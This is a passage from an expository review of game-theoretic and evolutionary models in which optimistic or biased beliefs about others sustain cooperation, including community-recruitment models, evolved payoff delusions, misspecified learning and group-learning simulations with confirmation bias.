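In the cooperation dilemma, the newcomers expect 99.3% cooperation. This belief cannot come true, because only about 93% of those who hold it cooperate themselves. Naive members can still keep cooperation well above the level it would reach if everyone knew the truth.

The present author also calculated an example from the same equation with a mean threshold of 0.7. If the learning and leaving rates are equal, half the members are naive at the equilibrium. About 78% of savvy members and 93% of naive members cooperate, or 85% overall. If every member were savvy, about 0.02% would cooperate. Learning must be much slower than in the coordination dilemma to eliminate the low equilibrium, which disappears only when r exceeds about 0.89. The learning rate can therefore be at most slightly higher than the leaving rate.

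The true level of cooperation stays about 14 percentage points below what newcomers expect, so members keep learning the truth and leaving, and others must keep replacing them. Some of the replacements are former members who return, after a time outside, with the same false belief they had before. The same person can therefore be fooled repeatedly in the model, which may be realistic for a fashion or a bubble but less so for a small community.

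A community crashes if its last members leave and nobody replaces them. Morsky and Akçay measure the danger with a ratio like the reproduction number of an infectious disease, namely the joining rate divided by the rate at which members become discouraged and leave:

R₀ = i / (ω(q̂ − p̄)y).

Here i is the joining rate, q̂ is the level newcomers expect and p̄ is the true level. The model can have a steady state with people both inside and outside the community only if R₀ is greater than 1.

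A crash can be more likely at an intermediate leaving rate than at a lower or higher one. For a joining rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 1, the present author calculates that R₀ is about 2.4 when the leaving rate is 0.1, about 0.9 when it is 0.5, and about 2.9 when it is 1. At a leaving rate of 0.5, members leave fairly quickly but cooperation is still low, so many are disappointed and the community empties. At a rate of 1, savvy members would leave so readily that those who remain are mostly naive or cooperative. The true level of cooperation is then close to what newcomers expect, so few people want to leave.

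Whether a community survives can also depend on its early history. For some joining rates, both an empty community and a thriving one are stable. Heavy recruitment at the beginning can then establish a community that later survives at a joining rate too low to have started it. Similarly, a community whose true level of cooperation is hard to see at first can establish itself and then survive faster learning, up to a point. Morsky and Akçay advise anyone building such a community to recruit heavily, keep the true level of cooperation obscure, and let disillusioned members leave easily.

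In the cooperation dilemma, the community can also go through cycles. Naive newcomers cooperate at a high level that they can't sustain. As they learn the truth, they become disillusioned and leave, until most of the remaining members are naive and cooperation rises again. In one simulation, communities that started close to the equilibrium settled there, while others fluctuated indefinitely. In another, with slower joining and a much longer period of discouragement, the community grew and collapsed quickly, then had almost no members until the next burst of growth. The authors compare these cycles to financial bubbles.

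### Four ways to misjudge others

In the model of Santos and colleagues, nobody leaves or learns the truth. Groups of 11 people form at random, and each cooperator contributes 1. If the number of cooperators in a group reaches a threshold, everyone in the group receives a benefit of 10 plus a share of the contributions multiplied by a factor f. In the main case f is 1.5, which makes contributing worthwhile for the individual once the group has passed the threshold. Full cooperation and full defection are then both Nash equilibria, and full cooperation is better for everyone.

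In one model, people repeatedly estimate how many others cooperate and usually switch to whichever action would have the higher payoff if the estimate were right. When estimates are accurate, there is a single tipping point. The population moves toward full cooperation if the share of cooperators starts above this point and toward full defection if it starts below.

In the model, cooperators and defectors can make different errors. Plotting the cooperators' error against the defectors' error gives four combinations. In over-trust, both groups overestimate cooperation, and in under-trust, both underestimate it. In false consensus, people overestimate how common their own choice is, so cooperators overestimate cooperation and defectors underestimate it. In false uniqueness, people underestimate how common their own choice is, so the errors are reversed.

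An invented example with simpler rules shows the effect of each combination. Suppose people want to cooperate whenever they think more than 60% of the population cooperates, and every error is 15 percentage points.

| Bias | Cooperators continue if the true share is above | Defectors start cooperating if the true share is above | What happens between 45% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | Cooperation falls below 60% and rises above it |
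| Over-trust | 45% | 45% | Cooperation rises |
| Under-trust | 75% | 75% | Cooperation falls |
| False consensus | 45% | 75% | Nobody changes |
| False uniqueness | 75% | 45% | Everyone wants to change |

Over-trust lowers the tipping point because people act as if the population has already passed it. Suppose half the population cooperates. People with accurate estimates would stop cooperating, but over-trusting people believe the share is 65%, so defectors begin to cooperate. The true share soon passes 60%, and from then on cooperating is the better choice even for someone who knows the true share. Under-trust raises the tipping point. A population in which 70% cooperate would reach full cooperation if people knew the true share, but under-trusting people think it is 55% and stop cooperating.

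False consensus can keep people from changing their behaviour. If 65% cooperate, cooperators think the share is 80% and defectors think it is 50%, so neither group sees a reason to change. In simulations by Santos and colleagues with populations of 1,000, only random changes of behaviour eventually broke this deadlock, leading to either full cooperation or full defection.

False uniqueness produces a deadlock in which people keep switching between cooperating and defecting, but the overall share of cooperators stops changing. If 65% cooperate, cooperators think the share is only 50% and give up, while defectors think it is 80% and join in. In the invented example, if people reconsider one at a time in random order, the share settles at 50%, where as many people give up as join in. If a group of 11 needed eight cooperators to produce the benefit, only about 11% of randomly formed groups would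 then have enough. In the other groups, cooperators would contribute without getting the benefit. Santos and colleagues describe this deadlock as the worst case for society.

Whether the mixed biases do harm depends on how much of the population cooperates at the start. In the example, a population that starts with 55% cooperating would fall to zero cooperation if its members knew the truth, so false consensus preserves some cooperation. A population that starts at 65% would rise to full cooperation if its members knew the truth, and false consensus prevents this. The authors describe both mixed biases as traps because they keep a population from reaching the best outcome, but this description leaves out the cases in which accurate beliefs would lead to less cooperation.

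### Pluralistic ignorance and incentives

Santos and colleagues connect false uniqueness with pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe their private opinions or behaviour differ from everyone else's. For example, the members of a group may all privately dislike heavy drinking but drink anyway because each thinks the others approve. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), language-model agents also conformed this way, and in seven of the eight models tested, a single dissenter rarely led to wider dissent.

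The two ideas coincide only when people do what they privately think right. If most people favour saving water but waste it because they assume nobody else cares, both their behaviour and their opinion are common. They underestimate how many others would be willing to cooperate, which is closer to under-trust.

The type of bias affects whether fines work. The authors added a fine for defectors, ranging from zero to the full cost of cooperating, and counted how many groups succeeded. With strong over-trust and f = 1.5, groups succeeded without any fine. Groups with false consensus needed a lower fine than groups with false uniqueness, and both needed a higher fine than groups with accurate beliefs. With strong under-trust, fines were largely ineffective.

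Over-trust can also do harm. When f is 0.8, contributing no longer benefits the individual once the group has passed its threshold. People who overestimate cooperation may then think the group has already succeeded and leave the work to others. The player in the ten-player game who expected all nine others to pay reasoned the same way. Whether an optimistic belief helps therefore depends on whether other people's cooperation makes one's own more or less worthwhile.

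People often think others are less cooperative than they really are. Surveys from China, the United States and Germany, cited by Santos and colleagues, found that people underestimate how many others support action on climate change. A researcher quoted by PsyPost reported that people overestimated the share of others who behave dishonestly by an average of about 14 percentage points. Learning the truth can make a population with these errors cooperate more, without anyone exaggerating how cooperative others are.

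### When the gain outlasts the false belief

In Morsky and Akçay's model, people follow a norm, make only optimistic errors, and can learn and leave. In the other model, people respond to estimated payoffs, can err in either direction, and can neither learn nor leave. In both models, however, we can distinguish two kinds of benefit by asking whether high cooperation would continue or collapse if everyone learned the truth.

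It continues in the coordination dilemma. Newcomers believe that 99.3% of members cooperate, and this self-fulfilling prophecy comes true when the community reaches the high equilibrium. Members then have nothing left to learn and no reason to be disappointed. It also continues after over-trust has brought a population to full cooperation with f = 1.5, because full cooperation is an equilibrium for people with accurate beliefs, so they needed the false belief only to get past the tipping point.

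In the cooperation dilemma, almost nobody would cooperate if recruitment stopped and everyone learned the truth. In the example with equal learning and leaving rates, cooperation stays at 85% only because half the members have not yet learned it. Newcomers' false beliefs also raise cooperation in the coordination dilemma, though by less, when learning is too fast for the community to escape low cooperation. At r = 0.20, cooperation is 26.8% while newcomers keep arriving, but it would fall back to 0.7% without them.

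A lasting gain is also possible when people misjudge how well others enforce the rules. Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, model a community of 20 people in which some members monitor the others and punish those who don't contribute. In their main example, contributing costs 1 and the expected punishment for not contributing is 0.25 per monitor, so contributing breaks even with four monitors. If people overestimate the expected punishment by half, contributing seems worthwhile with only three monitors, and if they underestimate it by a quarter, it takes six. Once enough people have joined, the actual punishment is enough to make contributing worthwhile, and the institution no longer depends on the error. They also found that random errors, too high as often as too low, made the institution easier to establish.

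A group may be able to reach the better outcome without false beliefs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) models two partly altruistic players who each choose whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual non-cooperation can both be equilibria of the same game, with the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are. False optimism is one way to move from the bad equilibrium to the good one. In the coordination dilemma, a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed it could do the same without anyone holding a false belief. Neither Morsky and Akçay nor Santos and colleagues compare false beliefs with such an alternative.

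Such a pledge would not work in the cooperation dilemma, where people will not sustain high cooperation if they know its true level. The false belief does sustain it, but partly to the believers' disadvantage. In the example with equal rates, 93% of naive members cooperate, but only 78% would if they knew the truth. About 15 in every 100 naive members therefore make a contribution that they would refuse if informed, and everyone benefits from it, including savvy members who contribute nothing.

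Hashidate also found that cooperation based on beliefs about others survives only if people are confident enough in those beliefs, and that it can unravel even when the beliefs are correct. Members who discover that a community once exaggerated its cooperation might therefore distrust its figures even after they become accurate. The savvy members in Morsky and Akçay's model never have this doubt, because they know the true level of cooperation exactly.

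Both groups of researchers also take the errors as given. Morsky and Akçay suggest that the errors could come from general human optimism, deliberate deception, or sharing being easier to see than failing to share. In some other models, the errors can change. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) studies two-player games in which each player's distorted view of the other must be a best response to the other's distortion. In *Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025), people's perceptions of their surroundings evolve as they play a public goods game.

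## Evolutionary models of whether false beliefs persist

In Morsky and Akçay's model, overestimating cooperation leads newcomers to contribute more, so the error might die out if people copied whoever earned the most. Evolutionary models test whether such errors spread or disappear. Each agent acts on its way of seeing its situation, and agents with higher material payoffs pass theirs on more often, through reproduction or imitation.

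In an evolutionary model, a belief spreads if the actions it causes earn more than other agents' actions do, so its truth has no direct effect. False beliefs can survive if other agents respond to the believers, if believers mostly meet each other, or if experience never reveals the mistake.

### Evolving a false picture of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated 500 agents who play this game without knowing its payoffs. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one agent cooperates, it receives U, which is negative, and the defector receives V, which is greater than 1. Each agent inherits its own perceived values of U and V, which may be wrong, and is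 subjectively rational in that it chooses the action that looks better according to those values.

The agents live on a random 3-regular graph, a randomly linked network in which everyone has three neighbours. In each cycle they play with their neighbours, and then a tenth of them die. A dead agent's neighbours compete to fill its place with their offspring, with chances proportional to the material payoffs they have just earned. Offspring inherit their parent's perceived payoffs, with a 5% chance of a small change. Agents also do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time, so they experience both actions.

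Suppose U is −0.3 and V is 1.3, so cooperating gives the other player about 4.3 times what the cooperator loses. A newborn agent assumes that its neighbour is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it perceives the true payoffs, it expects 0.35 from cooperating and 0.65 from defecting, so it defects. If it wrongly perceives U as 0.2 and V as 0.6, it expects 0.6 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting, so it cooperates.

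In simulations with these true payoffs, most agents evolved perceived payoffs that made cooperation the only rational choice, and none perceived a Prisoner's Dilemma. When Kaznatcheev and colleagues instead set U to −0.9 and V to 1.9, so that the benefit was only about 2.1 times the cost, most agents evolved a roughly correct picture of the game and cooperated much less.

The network explains much of this difference. Offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators mostly meet other cooperators, a pattern called assortment. An existing theory of such networks predicts that agents with fixed strategies and no beliefs will cooperate if the benefit is more than three times the cost. The agents in the simulation need a false belief to cooperate only because they always choose what looks best to them. A cooperator that began to perceive the true payoffs could exploit its neighbours and earn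 more for a while, so the belief benefits the population more than it benefits each agent at each moment.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues also studied quasi-magical thinking, a term that Shafir and Tversky introduced for acting as if one's choice could influence something it cannot, without explicitly believing that it does. Each simulated agent estimates how likely its neighbours are to cooperate when it cooperates, and makes a separate estimate for when it defects. In truth the two probabilities are equal, because neighbours choose without knowing what the agent will do. A quasi-magical thinker records two observations after each game: what the neighbour did, and what it would have done itself in the neighbour's place. If the agent has cooperated n times and neighbours cooperated in m of those games, the two kinds of learner estimate the chance of cooperation as

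ordinary: (m + 1) / (n + 2), quasi-magical: (m + n + 1) / (2n + 2).

After defecting n times, a quasi-magical thinker's estimate is (m + 1) / (2n + 2).

Suppose an agent has cooperated four times and defected four times, and its neighbours cooperated half the time in each case. An ordinary learner puts the chance that a neighbour will cooperate at 50%, whatever it does itself. A quasi-magical thinker puts it at 70% if it cooperates and 30% if it defects. Even with the true payoffs of −0.3 and 1.3, it expects a payoff of 0.61 from cooperating and 0.39 from defecting, so it cooperates. With −0.9 and 1.9, it expects 0.43 and 0.57, so it defects.

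Misperceived payoffs supported more cooperation than quasi-magical thinking did. When only perceived payoffs could evolve, cooperation survived somewhat beyond the point where the theory predicts its collapse. When agents knew the true payoffs and only quasi-magical thinking could evolve, they cooperated significantly less, even where they gave up little by cooperating. Kaznatcheev and colleagues plot the cooperation rates but do not state them. Because agents make random mistakes, the highest possible rate is about 90%.

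### Distortions that others can recognise

Assortment is unnecessary if players can recognise each other's distortions. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) assume that a player's perceived payoff is (1 − δ) times its own material payoff plus δ times its opponent's. Offspring inherit δ, which lies between 0 and 1. They call this a distorted perception, although a player who cares about others would act the same way without believing anything false.

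Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4.5, mutual defection gives each player 1, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player with δ below 0.1 always defects, and a player with δ above 0.2 always cooperates. A player with δ between 0.1 and 0.2 cooperates conditionally, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. Selfish players therefore cannot exploit conditional cooperators, who can still cooperate with each other.

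In the simulations, a lone defector received a payoff of 5, and cooperation evolved when the payoff for mutual cooperation was above 4, even if players met at random. This requires players to know each other's δ, which Salahshour and Couzin suggest they might learn from reputation or visible cues.

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) examines when a misspecified model can survive among people who learn from experience. Such a model leaves out the true situation, so no amount of evidence leads its holders to the truth. They can still learn by adopting the belief it allows that best fits their experience.

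He and Libgober compare the average material payoffs of two groups that hold different models and live in the same society. One group, the entrants, is very small. People meet at random in pairs, can tell which group their opponent belongs to, and do what seems best given their beliefs. The established model is evolutionarily stable if its holders earn at least as much as the entrants in every equilibrium, and fragile if they earn less in every equilibrium.

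An invented example, based on their model of two competing firms, shows how a false belief can pass this test. If total output were zero, the price would exceed the cost of making a unit by 12. Each unit that either firm produces lowers the price by 1. Two firms that know how output affects the price each make 4 units and earn 16. An entrant wrongly thinks that each unit lowers the price by only 0.5, so it produces more, and a rival that knows the truth cuts its output in response. The entrant ends up making 6 units and earning 18, while the rival makes 3 and earns 9. The entrant attributes the low price to weak demand, which fits the average price exactly, so it never discovers its mistake.

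The belief is adaptive for the firm that holds it, but it harms the firms as a group. When one firm holds it, the pair's total profit falls from 32 to 27. If every firm held it, each would make 4.8 units and earn only 11.52. Customers, who are outside the group, gain from the lower prices.

The entrant earns more only because its rival knows whom it is facing and backs down. If people could not tell which group an opponent belonged to, both groups would face the same mix of behaviour. In that case, He and Libgober show that misspecified entrants could not do strictly better than people who know the game and how others play it, because those people already choose the best response to that mix.

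Learning can make a false model more successful than a single false belief. He and Libgober give an example with two equally likely games, in which people with the correct model earn 0.35 on average. The best action to commit to differs between the games, and no entrant with one fixed belief can be sure of earning more than 0.35. Entrants with an illusion of control, who think that their results depend only on their own actions, average 0.4. Experience leads them to a different false belief in each game, and each belief makes them commit to the action that works best against a well-informed opponent.

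In Heller and Winter's biased-belief equilibrium, each player responds optimally to a distorted belief about what the other does. Neither player could earn a higher material payoff with a different distortion if the other's distortion stayed the same, taking into account how the other's behaviour would change.

For example, suppose two partners put in efforts x and y, and the first earns x(1 + 0.4y) − x²/2, so the best choice of x is 1 + 0.4y. With accurate beliefs, both partners choose about 1.67 and earn 1.39. If each overestimates the other's effort by two thirds, both choose 3 and earn 2.1. If one partner then learns the truth and works less, the other, who is still biased, notices and also works less. Their efforts settle at 1.91 and 2.27, and the partner who learned the truth earns 1.82. Switching to any other distortion while the other partner stayed biased would not earn that partner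 more than 2.1 either.

In this partnership, the misbelief benefits both the believer and the pair. The benefit depends on how the other partner reacts. If the other partner kept working at 3, a believer who learned the truth would work at 2.2 and earn 2.42.

### The centipede game and the dollar game

Misbelievers do not always benefit from being recognisable. He and Libgober show this with two games in which players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Some players know how their opponents behave at every turn. The misbelievers wrongly think that an opponent has the same probability of stopping at every turn, which they estimate from experience.

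In the centipede game, the players' joint payoff grows each time someone continues, but a player who continues gets less than by stopping if the opponent stops next. Suppose there are six turns, each decision to continue adds 2 to the joint payoff, and a player who continues just before the opponent stops gets 3 less than by stopping.

| Game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
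| First player stops at turn 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player stops at turn 2 | −3 | 5 |
| First player stops at turn 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second player stops at turn 4 | −1 | 7 |
| First player stops at turn 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Second player stops at turn 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 6 |

Two players who know the truth stop immediately, and both get nothing. The second player would stop at turn 6, so the first should stop at turn 5, so the second should stop at turn 4, and so on back to the start.

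Misbelievers avoid this chain of reasoning. If the second player continues at turns 2 and 4 and stops at turn 6, a misbeliever in the first role sees the second player stop at one turn in three and assumes a one-third chance of stopping at each. At turn 5, stopping pays 4, while continuing seems to offer a two-thirds chance of 6 and a one-third chance of 1, or 4.33 on average. The misbeliever continues and gets 1. The same error makes continuing attractive at earlier turns, where it does lead to higher payoffs.

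In the dollar game, the total starts at 1 and grows by 1 each time a player continues. Whoever stops takes it all, and the opponent gets nothing. The next table shows average payoffs when each player is equally likely to move first, misbelievers continue until turn 6, and well-informed players stop just before a misbeliever would.

| Player and opponent | Centipede game | Dollar game |
|---|---|---|
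| Well-informed player against another | 0 | 0.5 |
| Misbeliever against another | 5 | 3 |
| Well-informed player against a misbeliever | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Misbeliever against a well-informed player | 2.5 | 0 |

In both games, a society of misbelievers earns more than a society that knows the truth, but a well-informed player can exploit them. The outcomes differ because misbelievers fare differently when they are rare. In the centipede game, a rare misbeliever averages 2.5 against well-informed players, who earn 0 against each other, so the false belief spreads. Once it is common enough, well-informed players earn more than misbelievers by exploiting them. The two groups earn the same when 62.5% of the population are misbelievers. Everyone then averages about 4.06, which is more than the 0 a fully informed population would earn but less than the 5 a population of only misbelievers would earn.

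In the dollar game, a misbeliever earns nothing against a well-informed player, so well-informed players earn more whatever the proportion of each type. Selection on material payoffs therefore removes the false belief, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 0.5. The belief is good for the group but not adaptive for the individual believer, the reverse of the overproducing firm's belief.

The results for both games assume that players reach the equilibrium in which they continue for as long as possible. The centipede game also has an equilibrium in which misbelievers always stop immediately, learn nothing about their opponents and earn the same as everyone else.

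*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studies a centipede game in which the amount at stake doubles each turn. The agents reason step by step about what an opponent would do and make random errors. Some are unbiased, while optimists' errors lean towards stopping later. Saponara and colleagues chose two error rates to fit two sets of experiments with people. With the higher rate, optimists took over the whole population under strong selection, and with the lower rate they made up more than 60% of it. A strategy of stopping as early as possible died out.

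Saponara and colleagues regard that strategy as the rational one, but it is the best response only if opponents also stop early. An agent that knew how long the others continued would stop just before them. The optimists therefore outperformed a rigid strategy and agents who reasoned with unbiased errors, but Saponara and colleagues did not test the optimists against agents with accurate beliefs about the population.

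### Beliefs that succeed only when common

A misbelief can also fail when it is rare and succeed once it is common. He and Libgober call this a stability reversal and illustrate it with an investment game. In a version with invented numbers that meet their conditions, two players each choose a low or high investment. Each gets 2 if both choose low and 2.5 if both choose high. If only one chooses high, that player gets 0.5 and the other gets 3, so a player who knows the truth always chooses low.

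The misbelievers think that a fixed charge reduces everyone's returns. Because no such charge exists, returns are higher than they expect, and they explain the difference by overestimating how much extra investment raises returns. The less investment they see, the more they overestimate. When misbelievers are rare, they mostly meet players who invest little, so their overestimate is large enough to make them invest heavily against everyone. They get 0.5 when matched with the other players, who get 2 when matched with each other, so the belief dies out.

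When misbelievers are common, they mostly see each other's high investments and overestimate less. They still invest heavily with each other, but no longer with well-informed players. They get 2.5, while a well-informed newcomer gets 2, so well-informed newcomers cannot displace the misbelief. The society is better off with the misbelief, but the misbelief could not have spread from a few people.

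Assortment can determine which of two opposite errors survives. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, analyses competing firms that each receive private information about demand. Some overestimate how similar their rival's information is to their own. When such a firm receives good news, it assumes its rival did too and produced a lot. The price then turns out higher than the firm expected, so it concludes that output has little effect on price and produces more. If firms meet at random, this error raises the firm's profit at its rival's expense.

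If biased firms meet only each other, the same error harms them all. Underestimating the similarity helps them instead, because they think that output has a large effect on price and so produce less. Both firms then earn more, although a well-informed rival would exploit them. These results require firms to learn from experience how output affects price. He and Libgober found that when firms already know this, the direct effects of the two errors reverse.

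### Two errors that cancel out

A false belief can also survive without giving its holders any advantage. In Pin and Rozzi (2026), *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure*, people choose how much effort to make, and each person's material payoff depends only on their own effort x. It equals C − (α − x)², where α is the best level for that person's group and C is the highest possible payoff. Some people misjudge α. They also wrongly treat conforming to their peers as if it affected their payoff, and choose

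x = (1 − λ) × the level they believe is best + λ × their peers' average effort,

where λ is the weight they give to conformity.

Suppose the best effort is 10 for one group and 12 for another, people interact equally with both groups, and everyone's peers average 11. People in the first group who think the best effort is 5 will choose exactly 10 if λ is 5/6. People in the second group who think it is 15 will choose exactly 12 if λ is 3/4. Pin and Rozzi show that selection among people with the same misjudgement favours these values of λ. At these values, their payoffs match those of people who know the truth, so selection on payoffs does not remove the misjudgement.

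This works only if the best level lies between the level people believe is best and their peers' average. If people in the first group thought the best level was 15, no mixture of 15 and 11 would give 10. It also requires limited feedback. People see their payoff and their peers' average effort, but not α, and they may also be wrong about C, so they cannot tell that they have reached the highest possible payoff.

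Correcting only one error would do harm. If people in the first group stopped conforming but still believed that 5 was the best level, they would choose 5 and lose 25. The errors also cancel out only while their peers' average stays the same. If it rose to 13 for reasons that did not affect them, they would choose about 11.7 and lose 2.8, while someone who knew the truth would lose nothing. The model therefore explains how a misbelief can persist, but it does not show that anyone is better off with it than with the truth.

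### Which human misbeliefs could be adaptations

McKay and Dennett asked whether people evolved to hold any misbeliefs. They set aside delusions caused by a breakdown in the mind's normal working, and errors that any system with limited information will make. To count as an adaptation, a misbelief must have systematically helped people in the evolutionary past, and it must have been helpful in itself, unlike the distortion in their car-mirror example.

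The last requirement excludes many candidates. According to error management theory, if one kind of mistake does more harm than its opposite, selection favours a system that makes the less harmful mistake more often. A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off when someone makes toast is better than one that misses fires. But each false alarm is a nuisance, and the benefit comes from the alarm's sensitivity. In the same way, a person who mistakes a stick for a snake gains nothing from that particular error.

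McKay and Dennett concluded that, of the candidates they examined, only positive illusions met their criteria. These are unrealistically favourable views of one's own qualities, control over events and future. They cited research linking such illusions to better mental and physical health.

Several commentators disagreed. Flanagan (2009), in *"Can Do" Attitudes*, argued that some supposed positive illusions are hopes or attitudes, not beliefs. An athlete who tells herself that she will win may just be motivating herself. Dweck (2009), in *Why We Don't Need Built-In Misbeliefs*, objected that positive illusions are often harmful and are not universal. She thought it more plausible that people evolved a readiness to form beliefs than particular misbeliefs, because different beliefs help in different situations and cultures. Wilson and Lynn (2009) also considered the case for positive illusions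 weak, but thought adaptive misbeliefs in general were common.

McKay and Dennett's criteria concern benefits to the believer. An illusion could meet them and still harm the group, as the overproducing firm's belief does. A belief could also help a group while harming the believer, as when a fighter who thinks magic protects him from bullets takes risks that save his village.

Sperber replies that people get most of their misbeliefs from one another, which changes what selection acts on. Like Sperber, He and Libgober have cultural transmission in mind, and suggest that a school of thought gains followers when its current followers prosper. A misbelief could spread this way without being a biological adaptation, but only if people copy those who prosper. If they copy their neighbours regardless of success, as Doran's agents do, a belief can spread even if it lowers its holders' payoffs.

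## Simulations of groups that investigate a question with biased or differing beliefs

Some groups investigate a question, such as which of two drugs works better. A member who ignores good evidence usually learns less than one who takes it seriously. But philosophers of science including Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn argued that science needs some dogmatic members, because they keep defending and testing ideas that others would drop too soon. Researchers have tested this argument with simulations in which a group succeeds if its members end up agreeing on the truth.

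### The two-option model

The economists Bala and Goyal introduced the standard model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to scientific communities in 2007 and 2010. Agents repeatedly choose between option A, which they know succeeds half the time, and option B, whose success rate they don't know. In Zollman's 2007 version, B is slightly better than A, but the agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each agent starts with a random estimate of the probability that B is better.

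In every round, each agent picks the option it thinks is better and tries it a fixed number of times. It then sees its own results and those of its neighbours in a network, and uses Bayes' rule to update its probability that B is better. The agents learn nothing from trying A, since they already know its success rate. If they all come to prefer A, nobody tries B again and the group never discovers its mistake.

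An invented example shows how this can happen. Drug A cures half of all patients, and a new drug, B, is known to cure either 60% or 40%. The true figure is 60%. Three doctors, Ana, Ben and Carl, think B is probably better, so each gives it to ten patients. Ana cures only three, while Ben and Carl cure five each.

Each cure multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Ben's and Carl's results cancel out. Ana has four more failures than cures, so her results divide the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.

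| Probability that B is better | Before | After, if all three share results | After, if Ana and Carl are not in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 23% | 23% |
| Ben | 70% | 32% | 32% |
| Carl | 80% | 44% | 80% |

If all three share their results, they all go back to A because of Ana's bad luck and never try B again. There is about a 5% chance that so few of the first 30 patients are cured that all three give up on B.

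If Ana and Carl each talk only to Ben, Carl never hears of Ana's results and keeps prescribing B. Suppose he cures six of his next ten patients, which is typical for a drug with a 60% cure rate. When Ben hears of this, his probability that B is better rises to 51%, and he returns to B. After two rounds of similar results from Ben, Ana returns to B too.

Stubbornness can have the same effect. If all three share results but Carl starts 95% sure that B is better, Ana's results lower his confidence only to 79%. He continues with B, and his later results can persuade the others to return to it.

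Zollman simulated groups of three to ten agents and compared networks in which every agent is connected to every other with sparser ones, such as a cycle, in which each agent has two neighbours. Densely connected groups agreed faster but were more likely to agree on the wrong option. Groups did better when their members started with more extreme beliefs. Sparse connections and extreme starting beliefs both produce what Zollman called transient diversity, a period of disagreement that lasts long enough for the group to test the options properly and then ends.

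The result is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers a lone decision-maker's expected utility, because the theorem doesn't cover how that person's choices affect others. Ana's results are free evidence for Carl, and on average they improve his next choice. But they also affect which drug he tests, and so what everyone can learn later.

### Moderate and strong confirmation bias

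Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and trust evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and to resist evidence that does not. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, gave this bias to every agent in a version of the model in which B succeeds 50% of the time and A 49.9%. The agents don't know these rates, so they estimate each from a record of past successes and failures, which starts with a few random entries. In each round, every agent tries its preferred option 1,000 times and shares the results with all the others.

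An agent always accepts its own results. When it receives a result from another agent, it uses its own record to calculate the probability, λ, of exactly that number of successes. It then accepts the result with probability λᵗ, where t measures the strength of the bias and an agent with t = 0 accepts every result.

The next table gives examples for an agent with a very long record in which an option succeeded half the time. A report of 500 successes in 1,000 trials matches the agent's expectation exactly, and a report of 468 is about two standard deviations below it.

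| Strength of bias (t) | Chance of accepting a report of 500 successes | Chance of accepting a report of 468 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 1% |

Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups for each setting, with 3 to 11 agents per group. At every group size, stronger bias made the group more likely to agree on B. Agents who prefer B resist reports of its failures, so at least some of them usually keep testing it until the evidence convinces the others.

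The bias also slowed agreement. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while at t = 0.75 a few per cent still had not agreed after 30,000. Gabriel and O'Connor note that groups needing a decent option quickly may be better off without the bias.

As the table shows, biased agents also reject most of the reports that match their expectations exactly, including 84% of them at t = 0.5. The bias therefore greatly reduces communication as well as making it selective, and Zollman had already found that reduced communication can help. Gabriel and O'Connor compare biased groups only with groups that accept every report. A comparison with groups that lose the same share of reports at random would show how much the selectiveness contributes.

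Another finding suggests that the lost communication matters. When agents tried an option only 10 times per round, the bias helped less, although the problem was harder. With so few trials, each possible result is more likely, so agents reject fewer reports. At t = 0.5, an agent with the same long record would accept a report of five successes in ten about half the time.

In all these simulations, an agent has at least a small chance of accepting any report, so every group eventually agrees. In earlier work, Gabriel and O'Connor also studied a stronger bias that makes agents reject every sufficiently unlikely report. Agents who preferred A could then keep ignoring the evidence for B, so some groups split permanently into two camps. Too much of this bias made learning worse.

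Other biases can be harmful even without such a cutoff. Gabriel (2025) concluded that the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe what they have heard repeatedly, makes a network less likely to reach true beliefs.

### Where the benefit disappears

In Zollman's simulations, option B succeeded 50.1% of the time and option A 50%. An agent that tries B 1,000 times will get 501 successes on average, but chance typically moves the result by about 16 in either direction. About 46% of such batches contain fewer than 500 successes, which makes B look worse than A. If B succeeded 52.5% of the time, only about 5% of batches would be misleading.

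*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. It compared the cycle with the complete network, in which everyone is connected. The cycle reached the truth more often only when the problem was hard. Small differences between the options, small groups, and few trials per round made it hard.

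For ten agents making 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and zero when B succeeded 52.5% of the time or more. At 51%, the advantage was larger when agents made fewer trials per round.

In larger groups, the cycle's advantage in accuracy shrank and its delay grew. With 100 agents and B at 50.1%, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle always reached the truth but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

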